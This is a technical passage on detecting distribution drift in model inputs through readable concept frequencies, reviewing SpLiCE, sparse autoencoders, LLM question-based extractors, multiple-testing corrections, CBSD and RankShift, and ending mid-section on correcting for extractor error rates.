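Cosine similarity scores each phrase separately, so a photograph of a poodle can score highly for "poodle", "dog", "puppy" and "pet". SpLiCE (Bhalla et al.) instead searches for a few words or phrases whose embeddings add up to the image's embedding. Its vocabulary is the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of image captions, with near-duplicates removed.

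CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, so the method first subtracts the average embedding from each kind and rescales the results to length 1. Let z be the adjusted image embedding and C a matrix with one column for each word in the vocabulary. SpLiCE finds the weights w that solve

minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every weight w_j ≥ 0.

The first term measures how badly the weighted words reproduce the image embedding. The second penalises the sum of the weights, ‖w‖₁, which makes most weights exactly zero. With λ around 0.2 to 0.3, an image typically keeps between 5 and 20 words. Ideally, Bhalla and colleagues would minimise the number of words directly, subject to a minimum similarity to z, but that problem is much harder to solve. They exclude negative weights because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning.

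SpLiCE needs no labels or training, but it has to solve a problem with 15,000 unknowns for every image. Its solver handles 1,024 images at a time on a GPU and converges in fewer than 1,000 steps. This takes more computation than a cosine score, but probably not too much for most uses.

The words preserve much of the information CLIP uses to name objects and scenes. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy fell from 67% to 66% on one collection of scenes and from 92% to 83% on a collection of everyday objects. But the rebuilt embeddings were often no closer to the originals than those rebuilt from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in the embedding that isn't about content. A monitor that tracks only the words could miss drift in that information. The words do cover some photographic properties, though, as the results for individual images included "macro shot"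 and "blackandwhite bw".

### Features of a sparse autoencoder

With a classifier or a phrase, someone has to name the concept before the extractor can score it. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in unlabelled embeddings first and leaves the naming until later. It takes an embedding a and computes a list of feature values,

h = TopK(ReLU(W_enc a + b)),

then tries to rebuild the embedding as Dh. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. If six features have the values 0.2, 1.4, −0.3, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.1 before these two steps and K is 3, the output is 0, 1.4, 0, 0.9, 0 and 1.1. Training adjusts W_enc, b and D to make ‖a − Dh‖² small over many inputs. Because only K features can help to rebuild any one input, each feature tends to specialise.

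Zhou and colleagues used a very small version with 32 features and K = 3, so it describes each restaurant review or bird photograph with at most three features. For the reviews, they set aside a fifth of the data to train it and needed only ordinary processors.

To name a feature, a team can show a language model some inputs on which the feature is strong and others on which it is zero, and ask what distinguishes them. This takes a few calls per feature, regardless of how many inputs arrive later. Rocchi and colleagues say that naming is harder for images, where human annotation is still the standard method. Once the features are named, scoring each new input requires one embedding and one matrix multiplication.

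The features are unstable. Small changes in K, in the number of features or in the starting values can produce a very different set that rebuilds the embeddings equally well. A team that retrains the autoencoder may find that last month's feature for "mentions ambiance" no longer exists, so it should either freeze the autoencoder or recompute the reference data after every change. Rocchi and colleagues propose checking a new autoencoder against a concept bottleneck model by testing whether a few of the autoencoder's features can be combined to reproduce the labelled concepts.

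TopK also makes the feature frequencies depend on one another, so one change in the reviews can look like several. If every review has exactly three active features, the frequencies of all 32 features must add up to 300%. If the frequency of the ambiance feature rises from 52% to 88%, the other frequencies must fall by a total of 36 percentage points, even if reviewers write as much about food and service as before.

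### Yes/no questions to a language model

The most flexible extractor is a general-purpose language model that answers a question about each input. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) gives the example sentence "Apple is a technology company." When asked whether the text is about AI, sports or food, the model answers yes, no and no, so the scores are 1, 0, 0. The first answer is debatable, which illustrates a risk of the method. For images, a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can do the same job.

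Zhou and colleagues ask the model for a probability between 0 and 1 and tell it to answer 0 or 1 when possible. Their questions can cover properties that no existing classifier detects, such as whether a doctor's edit removes redundant sections from a clinical note. A team can score inputs without labeling any examples, but it needs some labels to tell how often the answers are wrong.

The drawback is the amount of computation each input requires. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses one model call per question, so asking 50 questions about each of 1,000 reviews takes 50,000 calls. It reduces the computation by limiting each answer to a single word or word fragment and by reusing intermediate calculations between calls.

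Zhou and colleagues report that with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the median run cost $2.26 for restaurant reviews and $13.59 for edits to clinical notes. If those runs reached their full length of 380 and 280 inputs, the cost was about 0.6 cents per review and 5 cents per note. Both figures include the automatic search for new questions, so a fixed list of questions of similar length should be cheaper. A hospital with 100 images a day could easily afford these prices, but a service with a million inputs would pay between $6,000 and $50,000 a day.

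A team can avoid most of these calls by training a smaller network to imitate the large model's answers. Benara and colleagues trained one on 123,203 short passages of text. It answers all 674 of their questions in a single pass, and it agreed with the large model on 88.5% of answers. They used the answers to predict brain activity in people listening to stories, and switching to the smaller network lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.111. But each prediction combined many answers, which reduced the effect of individual errors, and a monitor that reports one question at a time would not have this benefit.

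To save money, a team might also ask fewer questions. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) arranges questions from general to specific and finds that, when only a few can be asked, general ones produce better embeddings than randomly chosen specific ones. This may not hold for monitoring. If 80% of reviews mention food, a rise in mentions of vegan dishes from 2% to 6% will hardly change the share of reviews that get a yes to "Does the review mention food?"

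Zhou and colleagues ask each question about each input in a separate call, so that no answer depends on the other inputs or questions. They also repeat failed calls rather than filling in a default answer, because the failure rate might change over time. These precautions are meant to keep the extractor the same throughout, but a team cannot guarantee that if the provider silently replaces the model.

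### Tracking known trends

Three studies have used text-based concept scores to describe a known shift. Moayeri and colleagues compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, whose photographs were taken in people's homes and are difficult for ImageNet models to classify. They computed each image's "indoors" score from the embeddings of a standard ImageNet model. The scores were clearly higher for ObjectNet, and the difference was significant under a KS test.

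The result shows that a phrase can capture an important difference between two datasets. But it's an easy case, because the researchers knew what distinguished ObjectNet and the difference affected the whole collection. They suggest keeping a bank of concepts and automatically flagging those that shift, but did not test such a system.

Bhalla and colleagues followed a more gradual change in Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs from model years 1991 to 2012. For each year, they compared SpLiCE's weights for "yellow" and "convertible" with the actual shares of yellow cars and convertibles. The weights generally followed the true trends, including a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s.

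Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, repeated the exercise with scores from inside CLIP. Their method applies to versions of CLIP in which the last layer combines information from different parts of the image through several parallel units called attention heads. The image embedding is then an exact sum,

f(x) = Σₙ Σₕ r^(n,h)(x),

where r^(n,h)(x) is the contribution that passes from neuron n through head h. Each contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so it can be compared with a phrase. For each concept, the researchers selected the five neuron-head pairs closest to the word and divided the size of their contribution by the size of the whole output.

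A single pass through the network gives the contributions of tens of thousands of neuron-head pairs, so the method takes little compute for large datasets. The pairs are also more specific than single neurons. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, while its pair with one head responded most strongly to clothing with butterflies on it. Many pairs still respond to several unrelated things, so naming a pair after the closest word may not cover everything it responds to.

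Bu and Gandelsman report average correlations of 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible", which they describe as correlations between the score and the true proportion. However, the statistic they name, the point-biserial correlation, relates a number to a yes/no variable, so the figures may instead measure how well the score separates yellow cars from other cars within each year. That would be useful evidence about the extractor, but a score can separate cars well within every year while its average drifts for another reason, such as a change in photographic style.

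These studies show that concept scores can follow real trends. None sets an alarm threshold or runs repeated trials with and without a change, so they don't measure detection power or false alarm rates. They also report only a few chosen concepts, but a monitor that tested all 15,000 SpLiCE words would need a strict correction for multiple tests.

### From scores to frequencies

The most direct way to get a concept frequency is to choose a threshold and treat the concept as present in every input that scores above it. Yes/no answers need no threshold, and 0.5 is a common one for a classifier's probability. Cosine similarity has no natural dividing line, so a team needs some labelled images to find a value that separates images with the concept from those without it.

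Another option is to set the threshold from the scores themselves. When Moayeri and colleagues search for images that match a description, they require scores at least three standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 0.13% of the reference images will pass, whether the concept appears in 1% of them or in half. A later rise from 0.13% to 0.5% would be a valid sign of change, but neither number measures how common the concept is.

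A monitor can also skip the threshold and track the mean score. If the scores are well-calibrated probabilities, so that 70% of the images with a score of 0.7 show a device, the mean estimates the concept frequency. A mean cosine score can't be read this way, because a rise from 0.21 to 0.22 could come from a few images with a new object or from a slight change in all of them. But the mean keeps information that a threshold discards, which can matter for detecting drift, as it did for softmax outputs in the 2019 benchmark.

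For the Stanford Cars experiment, Bhalla and colleagues instead summarized a concept by its share of total weight, which is the weight on one word divided by the weight on all words. They note that this share has no meaningful unit.

| Year | Yellow cars | Weight on "yellow" per yellow car | Total weight per photo | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.6% |
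| 3 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.0% |

In year 1, a tenth of the cars are yellow, but "yellow" has only 2% of the weight because other words are needed to describe each car's shape and surroundings. In year 2, busier backgrounds add weight to other words, which reduces the share for "yellow". In year 3, many of the yellow cars are taxis, and the solver gives "taxi" half of the weight that "yellow" would otherwise get. In year 4, the number of yellow cars has doubled, but the share for "yellow" is the same as in year 1.

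Substitution of this kind is likely in practice. Bhalla and colleagues found that nouns dominate SpLiCE's results and suggest that a noun often replaces an adjective, as "lemon" can replace "yellow" and "fruit". The weights can also be very small. In Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs with artificially chosen backgrounds, "bamboo" had the highest weight of any word for land birds in the training images, at only about 0.02. Its weight fell to 0.01 in the test images, which have a more even mix of backgrounds. The fall is a sign of drift, but the weights don't measure the percentage of photographs that contain bamboo.

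A team that wants percentages from SpLiCE can count the photographs in which "yellow" has a nonzero weight. The result is the share of photographs for which the solver used the word, which depends on λ because a larger penalty leaves fewer words. If λ and the vocabulary are fixed, the team can compare the counts from two periods with a chi-squared test. Comparing shares of total weight requires a different test, such as a permutation test, because those shares aren't counts of photographs.

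## Testing a fixed list of concepts for change

Once an extractor has reduced a batch of X-rays to counts, such as 40 images out of 400 with an implanted device, standard statistical tests can compare the counts from two periods. But a team that monitors 100 concepts runs 100 tests at once, so it must either accept more false alarms or collect more data. Whether readable concepts still improve detection depends mostly on how many of their counts change when the inputs change.

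### Comparing one concept frequency

Let p₁ be the share of n₁ reference inputs in which the extractor finds a concept, p₂ the share of n₂ new inputs, and p̄ the share in both samples pooled. The two-proportion test computes

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. A two-sided test at the 5% level covers falls as well as rises, and raises an alarm when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When there are two outcomes, z² equals the X² of the chi-squared test, so the two tests give the same p-value. For example, the earlier counts of 40 and 60 out of 400 give a z of 2.14 and an X² of 4.57.

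The chi-squared test also works for concepts with more than two values. Suppose the hospital records whether each X-ray shows a patient standing, a patient lying down, or a side view. The counts are 240, 80 and 80 in the reference data and 210, 110 and 80 in the new data. X² is 6.74, above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for three values. The images of patients lying down contribute 4.74 of that total, so the test also shows where most of the change is.

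Both tests rely on approximations that become inaccurate when the expected counts are very small (below about five), and Fisher's exact test is safer in that case. Both tests also assume that inputs are independent, and repeat scans of the same patient are not independent.

### How many inputs a test needs

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of inputs needed in each of two equal samples:

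n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares and p̄ is their average. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. To detect a rise in implanted devices from 10% to 15%, the hospital needs 686 images in each sample, or about a week of new X-rays at 100 a day. If it has years of earlier images and can treat the 10% as exactly known, about 320 new images are enough.

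Hickey and colleagues point out that halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the sample size needed. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12.5% takes about 2,500 images in each sample. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,750, although it is the same 50% relative increase as the rise from 10% to 15%. Rare concepts are therefore hard to monitor unless they become several times more common.

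At the other extreme, a service with a million inputs in each sample would usually get an alarm for a rise from 10% to 10.1%. Clinical researchers deal with this by deciding in advance on the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Hickey and colleagues stress that a statistician cannot choose that number, because it depends on clinical judgement. A monitoring team can set the smallest change that matters for each concept and report a confidence interval with every alarm. With 686 images in each sample and observed shares of 10% and 15%, the 95% interval for the rise runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so the team would know the direction of the change but not much about its size.

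### Correcting for a long list

If a team tests 100 independent concepts at the 5% level without correction, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. With the Bonferroni correction, a concept raises an alarm only if its p-value is at or below 0.0005. For the hospital's week of 686 images, this lowers the power to detect the rise in devices from 80% to about 25%. Restoring the power to 80% requires 1,633 images in each sample.

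| Concepts tested | p-value needed | Images in each sample | Days at 100 images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 686 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1,164 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 1,633 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 2,097 | 21 |
| 15,000 | 0.0000033 | 2,636 | 27 |

The table gives the sample sizes for 80% power to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in one concept. The first few concepts add the most to the required sample. Going from one concept to 100 more than doubles it, but going from 100 to 15,000, the size of SpLiCE's vocabulary, adds only about 60%. So a team that already monitors 100 concepts loses little power by adding 50 more, though it may have to pay for the extra scoring.

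The Bonferroni correction is barely stricter than necessary for independent tests, although people often describe it as too strict, as Lin (2025) explains in *STATS 300C*, a set of notes on a Stanford statistics course. With 100 independent concepts and a 5% target, the corrected false alarm rate is 4.9%, so a cleverer threshold would gain very little. The correction can be too strict when concepts are correlated. For example, patients on a ventilator usually also have a breathing tube, so an X-ray that shows one will often show the other.

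A permutation test can account for this overlap. The detector repeatedly shuffles images between the old and new sets, recording the largest of the 100 z-scores each time. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these largest values. Each image keeps all of its concepts when shuffled, so the threshold reflects how the concepts occur together.

After an alarm, the team also has to decide which concepts to report as changed. Under the Bonferroni rule, the probability of reporting even one unchanged concept is at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/K, where K is the number of concepts, and reports every concept up to that point. If the five smallest of 100 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0013, 0.0018 and 0.0024, and all the others are large, Bonferroni reports only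 one concept, while Benjamini–Hochberg reports all five. *multiplicity selection modern statistical inference* (2026), a draft textbook, cautions that the procedure limits the average share of false reports but does not guarantee that every reported concept has changed. That is probably acceptable for a list of leads to investigate.

None of these corrections accounts for repeated testing over time, so false alarms still add up from batch to batch.

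### Changes in one concept and changes in many

The alternative to testing concepts one at a time is to add up the evidence. The sum-of-squares test computes

T = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_K²

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution. For 100 independent concepts, T averages 100 when nothing has changed, and the 5% threshold is 124.3. Like MMD, this test combines every coordinate into one number.

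Suppose one of the 100 concepts shifts by 5 standard errors, about what a rise from 10% to 15% produces with 2,200 images in each sample. Spreading the same total squared shift evenly across all 100 concepts would move each by only 0.5 standard errors, or from 10% to about 10.5%. The table compares the two tests in these two cases and two in between, with an overall false alarm rate of 5%.

| Concepts that shift | Shift in each, in standard errors | Power of corrected single-concept tests | Power of sum-of-squares test |
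|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 94% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 53% | 50% |
| 25 | 1 | 18% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 14% | 50% |

The sum-of-squares test has the same power in every row because its power depends only on the total squared shift. Testing concepts separately is much better for a sparse shift and much worse for a dense one. The contrast is much larger with longer lists. In Lin's simulations of a million tests, when four had a shift of 5.45 standard errors, Bonferroni detected the change about 94% of the time and the sum of squares about 6%. When 2,400 had a shift of 1.1 standard errors, Bonferroni detected it about 6% of the time and the sum of squares about 66%.

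Naming the right concepts makes an alarm easier to read, and these calculations suggest why it can also increase power. Suppose an embedding's 100 coordinates contain the same information as the 100 concept scores, but are rotated so that each coordinate mixes all the concepts. Rotation leaves the total squared shift unchanged, so a shift of 5 standard errors in one concept could become a shift of 5/√100 = 0.5 standard errors in every coordinate. A sum-of-squares test would detect the shift half the time in either representation. Separate tests would detect it 94% of the time on the concepts but only 14% of the time on the embedding coordinates.

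Conversely, a change that lies along one coordinate of the embedding may be spread thinly over the whole list of concepts. Real embeddings also contain information that no listed concept describes, so they are not just rotated concept lists. Still, the calculation fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose concept monitors were faster than embedding monitors on the restaurant reviews but slower on the clinical notes.

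Nobody knows beforehand how many concepts will change, and the best test depends on that number. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) shows how for large numbers of coefficients in a linear regression. Sum-of-squares tests are essentially optimal when the number of nonzero coefficients is at least about the square root of the total. Testing coefficients separately is optimal when the number is at most about the fourth root. Applied loosely to 100 concepts, this favors the sum of squares when ten or more change and separate tests when three or fewer do. Both can do badly in between.

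For that middle range they suggest a method based on *higher criticism*, an idea of the statistician John Tukey. It counts how many p-values fall below a cut-off t and compares the count with what chance would produce:

HC = max over t of (F(t) − t) / √(t(1 − t)/K),

where F(t) is the share of the K p-values that are at most t. If six of 100 concepts have p-values below 0.01, where chance would give one, the ratio at that cut-off is about 5. The method tries many cut-offs, so the user doesn't have to guess how many concepts will change. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* proves that, in an idealised model of independent normal scores, it succeeds wherever the best possible test does. An alarm of this kind points to a group of concepts with low p-values, some of which will be there by chance.

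### Changes that no listed concept captures

A new scanner might add a faint grid to every X-ray. If none of the 100 concepts responds to the grid, their frequencies stay the same, and the monitor raises an alarm only at its false alarm rate of about 5%. More images won't help. In the calculations above, they increase power by shrinking the standard error relative to the shift, but here the shift is zero.

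A team can detect some changes in how concepts combine by also testing pairs of concepts. In the earlier example of devices that came to appear only in portable images, neither concept's frequency changed, but the share of images with both rose from 2% to 10%. A team with 100 concepts could add all 4,950 pairs to its tests. Even after correcting for 5,050 tests, it would need only about 500 images in each sample to detect this change with 80% power. However, adding the pairs would increase the sample size needed to detect a single concept's rise from 10% to 15%, from 1,633 images to about 2,420. There are 161,700 possible combinations of three concepts, and many are too rare to count.

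Tests on all the columns together don't require a list of combinations. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tried several tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They injected four kinds of drift into 11 columns. For the stronger drifts, a fast version of MMD detected 80.4% of the affected stretches of data and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the unaffected ones. It could not reliably detect the weakest drifts, which altered fewer than 0.6% of rows.

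In the same study, separate KS tests on each column, with a Bonferroni correction, raised an alarm on every stretch of data, whether or not it contained drift. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to columns that worked like identification numbers, combined with a difference in how they sampled the old and new data. This is weak evidence about column tests in general, but a list of concepts can have a similar problem. The concept "has a 2025 date stamp" will trigger an alarm on every batch from 2026, even if the other 99 concepts on the list don't change.

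A practical compromise is to run the concept tests alongside one test on embeddings, with a false alarm rate of 2.5% for the concept tests as a group and 2.5% for the embedding test. In the idealised example with 100 scores, the concept tests would still detect a 5-standard-error shift in one concept 91% of the time instead of 94%. The sum-of-squares test would detect an evenly spread shift 38% of the time instead of 50%. The team loses some power to detect dense shifts but may notice the grid if the embedding responds to it.

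### Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection

Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, ran an early direct comparison of concept tests with standard drift detectors. Their method, Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection (CBSD), adapts black box shift detection by testing predicted concepts in place of the deployed model's outputs. It has four steps:

1. Train a concept bottleneck model on the original data, using labels for every concept.
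2. Pass the reference images and the new images through the part of the model that predicts concepts.
3. Test each concept for a difference between the two sets of predictions.
4. Raise an alarm if at least one concept has shifted, and rank the concepts by how much they contributed.

One version, CBSDs, tests the softmax probabilities for each concept value, using MMD or KS tests with a Bonferroni correction. The other, CBSDh, keeps only the most likely value of each concept and compares counts with a chi-squared test. For the ranking, the researchers define a *concept shift score*. If tᵢ is the test statistic for concept i, then

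CSSᵢ = tᵢ / (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_k).

If the statistics for size, shape and position are 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, the scores are 75%, 15% and 10%. Statistics of 0.030, 0.006 and 0.004 give the same scores, so the ranking is meaningful only after a test has shown that something changed. Chi-squared statistics also tend to be larger for concepts with more values, so if the raw statistics go into the formula, a concept with 40 values would get a much higher score than one with three, even on unchanged data.

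#### The experiments

The researchers used two collections of computer-generated images, each labelled perfectly by the program that drew it. dSprites contains small black-and-white pictures of a square, an ellipse or a heart, in six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis. The researchers used 100,000 of these images, and the deployed model's task was to name the shape. 3dshapes contains colour pictures of an object in a room, which vary in the object's shape, size and colour, the colours of the floor and wall, and the viewing angle. The researchers used 50,000 of these, and the task was to identify the combination of shape and size.

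The changes, the 5% significance level and the sample sizes (10 to 10,000 new images) closely followed the 2019 benchmark. The researchers also introduced a new kind of change, adding or removing images with a particular concept value, such as one size. They ran every configuration 100 times and repeated the whole process five times to estimate uncertainty.

The CBSD paper compares CBSD with black box shift detection on softmax outputs and on predicted classes. It also compares CBSD with principal component analysis and sparse random projection, which compress the pixels without using labels. It leaves out the old-versus-new classifier and MMD on an untrained autoencoder, although the autoencoder method was one of the best detectors in the 2019 benchmark.

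When images of one shape disappeared from dSprites, CBSD and black box shift detection did about equally well, and the pixel methods failed. CBSD also detected changes in the mix of sizes or positions. Tests on the deployed model's predicted classes never detected these changes, and tests on its softmax outputs detected them only in some cases with large samples. Like the diagnostic networks that Roschewitz and colleagues studied, a network trained to classify shapes probably discards much of the information it doesn't need for that task.

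The results on 3dshapes were similar, except that tests on the single most likely value did better than tests on softmax probabilities, the opposite of the 2019 result. Wijaya and colleagues attribute this to very small differences between neighbouring classes, which leave the probabilities near the boundary. Reducing a score to a yes or no before counting can therefore help or hurt, and a team would have to try it both ways on its own data.

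The rankings were mostly right. Shape came first when a shape was missing, size when the mix of sizes changed, and the two position concepts when the images were shifted sideways or up and down. However, random noise appeared mainly as a change in size and rotation, although it changes neither, so a person who read only the ranking would have looked for the wrong cause.

#### Whether CBSD is better than the alternatives

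Wijaya and colleagues conclude that CBSD matched or beat the other detectors in all cases. The largest gains came in tests that favoured it, because they trained the concept predictor on labels for size, rotation and position, then changed the mix of those same factors. The dSprites model behind black box shift detection was trained only on shape labels. The comparison therefore shows the value of extra labels at least as much as the value of readable concepts. A fairer comparison would be with a detector that uses an embedding from a network trained on all the same labels, or from one trained without labels. Another informative test would be to leave one factor off the concept list and then change it.

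The researchers describe black box shift detection and CBSD as performing similarly overall on noise and image transformations, which are less closely tied to the list. This is a respectable result for a readable method, but it isn't evidence that CBSD has greater power.

They also report that CBSD gave smaller p-values than black box shift detection for every kind and size of shift, and treat this as more confident detection. Smaller p-values on changed data are an advantage only if the test keeps its false alarm rate at the stated level on unchanged data. Halving every p-value from a valid test would make its detections look more confident, but it would also double the false alarms at the 5% level.

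The experiments included a case without shift, but the text reports no separate false alarm rate for it, and the captions of the detection accuracy plots mention only shifted data. This matters most for CBSDh, because the paper specifies a Bonferroni correction for the KS tests but mentions none for the chi-squared tests. If CBSDh tested each of the five dSprites concepts at the 5% level and raised an alarm when any test was significant, its false alarm rate would be about 23%, assuming independent tests. Some of its advantage over the single chi-squared test on predicted classes could then come from a looser threshold. That would not explain why tests on predicted classes completely missed the changes in size, so the basic finding probably holds.

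These images were also unusually easy to read, and few extractors will be as accurate on X-rays or restaurant reviews. On 3dshapes, the extractor identified every concept with 100% accuracy. On dSprites, it was 100% accurate for shape and size, 87% and 88% for the two position coordinates, and 52% for rotation, still far better than guessing among 40 values.

### Counting log messages with RankShift

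Computer logs provide a test on real data in which the categories are already readable. Ahmed (2026), in *RankShift*, monitors the mix of messages that a system produces, such as the share of failed sign-ins from each source. Let qᵢ be the share of category i in normal reference data, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero, and pᵢ its share in a new time window. The score is

X = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ.

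Multiplying this score by the number of events in the window gives Pearson's chi-squared statistic for comparing counts with fixed expected shares. Each term shows how much one category contributes. In Ahmed's illustration, one source grows from 2% to 30% of failed sign-ins while the total stays at 100 a minute, so a monitor that tracked only the number of failures would miss the change. That source contributes 0.28²/0.02 = 3.92 of the total score of 4.00. Unlike the concept shift score, these contributions keep their absolute size, so they are small when little has changed.

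Ahmed doesn't use the chi-squared distribution to set the alarm threshold. RankShift scores n further windows of normal data and compares the new score with them:

p-value = (1 + number of normal windows that score at least X) / (n + 1).

Ranking a new window's score against the scores of past normal windows, called calibration windows, keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level as long as future normal windows behave like the calibration windows. The method works for any score, including one based on correlated concepts, but it needs a long history. With 18 calibration windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 5.3%, so a hospital that tests monthly batches would need 19 normal months before the monitor could raise any alarm at the 5% level. Calibrating a single score for the whole list is much more practical than calibrating 100 concepts separately, which would take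 1,999 windows with a Bonferroni correction.

#### Detection and false alarms

Ahmed tested RankShift on three public log datasets. HDFS covers 575,061 blocks of data in a distributed file system, with 29 types of event. BGL and Thunderbird come from supercomputers. Ahmed divided BGL into one-hour windows, with 644 categories, and Thunderbird into one-minute windows, with 1,025 categories. He compared RankShift with an autoencoder trained on the same counts, which flags windows it cannot reconstruct well.

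| Logs | AUROC, RankShift | AUROC, autoencoder | False alarms at the 5% level | Anomalies detected at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 0.999 | 1.000 | 4.1% | 100% |
| Thunderbird | 0.983 | 0.949 | 4.6% | 21% |
| BGL | 0.699 | 0.864 | 3.8% | 76% |

The last two columns are for RankShift alone. On HDFS and Thunderbird, a simple readable count did about as well as the autoencoder or better, but on BGL it was clearly worse. The Thunderbird results also show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. RankShift nearly always ranked anomalous windows above normal ones, but it detected only a fifth of the anomalous windows at a 5% false alarm rate, and only 2.4% at a 1% rate.

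The false alarm rates stayed below the requested level in all three collections, which is better evidence than Wijaya and colleagues provide for CBSD. But the test was easy because Ahmed randomly divided normal windows from the same period into reference, calibration and test sets, so the test windows were bound to resemble the calibration windows. A deployed monitor has to judge new data against old data, which can be much harder. On BGL, the AUROC fell from 0.923 with a random split to 0.699 when the first half of the log served as the reference for the second.

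Dividing by qᵢ makes RankShift sensitive to rare categories and much less sensitive to common ones. Ahmed tested this by moving events between categories in normal BGL windows without changing the total. When the events moved into rare categories, RankShift's AUROC was 0.787 and the autoencoder's was 0.771. When they moved into common categories, RankShift's fell to 0.398 and the autoencoder's to 0.594. A value below 0.5 means RankShift tended to score the altered windows as more normal than the originals. The two-proportion test divides by p̄(1 − p̄), so it also gives extra weight to rare concepts. A team that cares most about common concepts should check the test's power for those separately.

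#### How far log categories resemble concepts

Log categories and concepts are both readable labels that a monitor can count, and an alarm on either can identify the label whose count changed. RankShift is therefore good evidence that readable counts can compete with a neural network when the changes show up in the categories. Concept monitors could also adopt its calibration method almost unchanged.

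The formula itself is harder to apply to concepts because they can overlap. Each log message belongs to exactly one category, so the shares add up to 100%, but an X-ray can show a pacemaker and also come from a portable scanner. With overlapping concepts, the formula would count some changes more than once, and the total would no longer follow Pearson's distribution. Rank calibration could still produce a valid threshold, but each concept's contribution would be harder to interpret.

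RankShift also assigns any log message that matches no known template to OTHER, so a flood of unfamiliar messages at least makes that category grow. A list of concepts has no such category unless the team adds one, such as "none of the listed findings is visible". Even then, the category's name is of limited use for identifying what changed. Ahmed tested RankShift on recorded network attacks from addresses that were all missing from the reference list. Its top five candidates included 23% of the attacking addresses, compared with 64% for a simple ranking by current traffic. Rises and falls within OTHER can also cancel out, in which case the score doesn't reflect them.

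The anomalies in these logs were mostly faults in a running system, which may not resemble a lasting change in a model's inputs. The log categories were also much easier to identify than most concepts, because a fixed parser always puts the same message into the same category, while a concept extractor has to infer which concepts each image contains.

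## Errors in reading concepts and the false alarms they cause

Unlike a log parser, a concept extractor makes mistakes, so the share of X-rays in which it finds an implanted device differs from the share that actually show one. If the error rate is constant, the mistakes reduce the monitor's power but cause no extra false alarms. Drift can also change the error rate, which is a bigger problem because the monitor may then report a change in a concept whose true frequency has stayed the same.

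### True and measured frequency

Let p be the true frequency of a concept. The extractor's sensitivity, Se, is the share of images with the concept in which it finds the concept. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of images without the concept in which it correctly finds nothing, so its false positive rate is 1 − Sp. The measured frequency adds up the correct and the mistaken findings:

m = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

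Suppose the extractor has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. When 10% of images show a device, the extractor correctly reports a device in 8% of all images and wrongly reports a device in another 4.5%, so the measured share m is 12.5%. When the true share is 15%, m is 16.25%, so a true rise of 5 percentage points appears as a rise of only 3.75.

The shrinkage factor is Youden's index, J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here. By the sample-size formula for two proportions, the hospital needs about 1,370 images in each sample for 80% power at the 5% level, compared with 686 for a perfect extractor. If sensitivity were 0.60 and specificity 0.90, it would need about 3,400.

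The false alarm rate stays at 5% in all these cases, because the same errors affect the reference images and the new ones.

### When the error rates change

Suppose the true share stays at 10%, but a new scanner shows cables and clips more sharply and the extractor misclassifies some of them as pacemaker leads. If specificity falls to 0.90, the measured frequency rises from 12.5% to 17%, a larger rise than the real increase in devices caused. With 1,370 images in each sample, the test would raise an alarm about 91% of the time.

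The inputs have changed, so a monitor that reported only "drift" would be correct. But a concept monitor wrongly reports that devices have become more common, and the radiology department might look for the cause in the cardiac ward instead of the scanner.

For a rare concept, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. Here, 90% of images show no device, so a one-percentage-point drop in specificity raises the measured frequency by 0.9 points, while the same drop in sensitivity lowers it by only 0.1. Larger samples make false alarms from such drops more likely. With about 22,000 images in each sample, a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.94 triggers an alarm 80% of the time.

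Changing error rates can also hide drift. If devices rise to 15% while sensitivity falls to 0.55, the measured frequency stays at exactly 12.5%.

### Correction with hand-labelled images

A team that knows the error rates can solve the formula for p:

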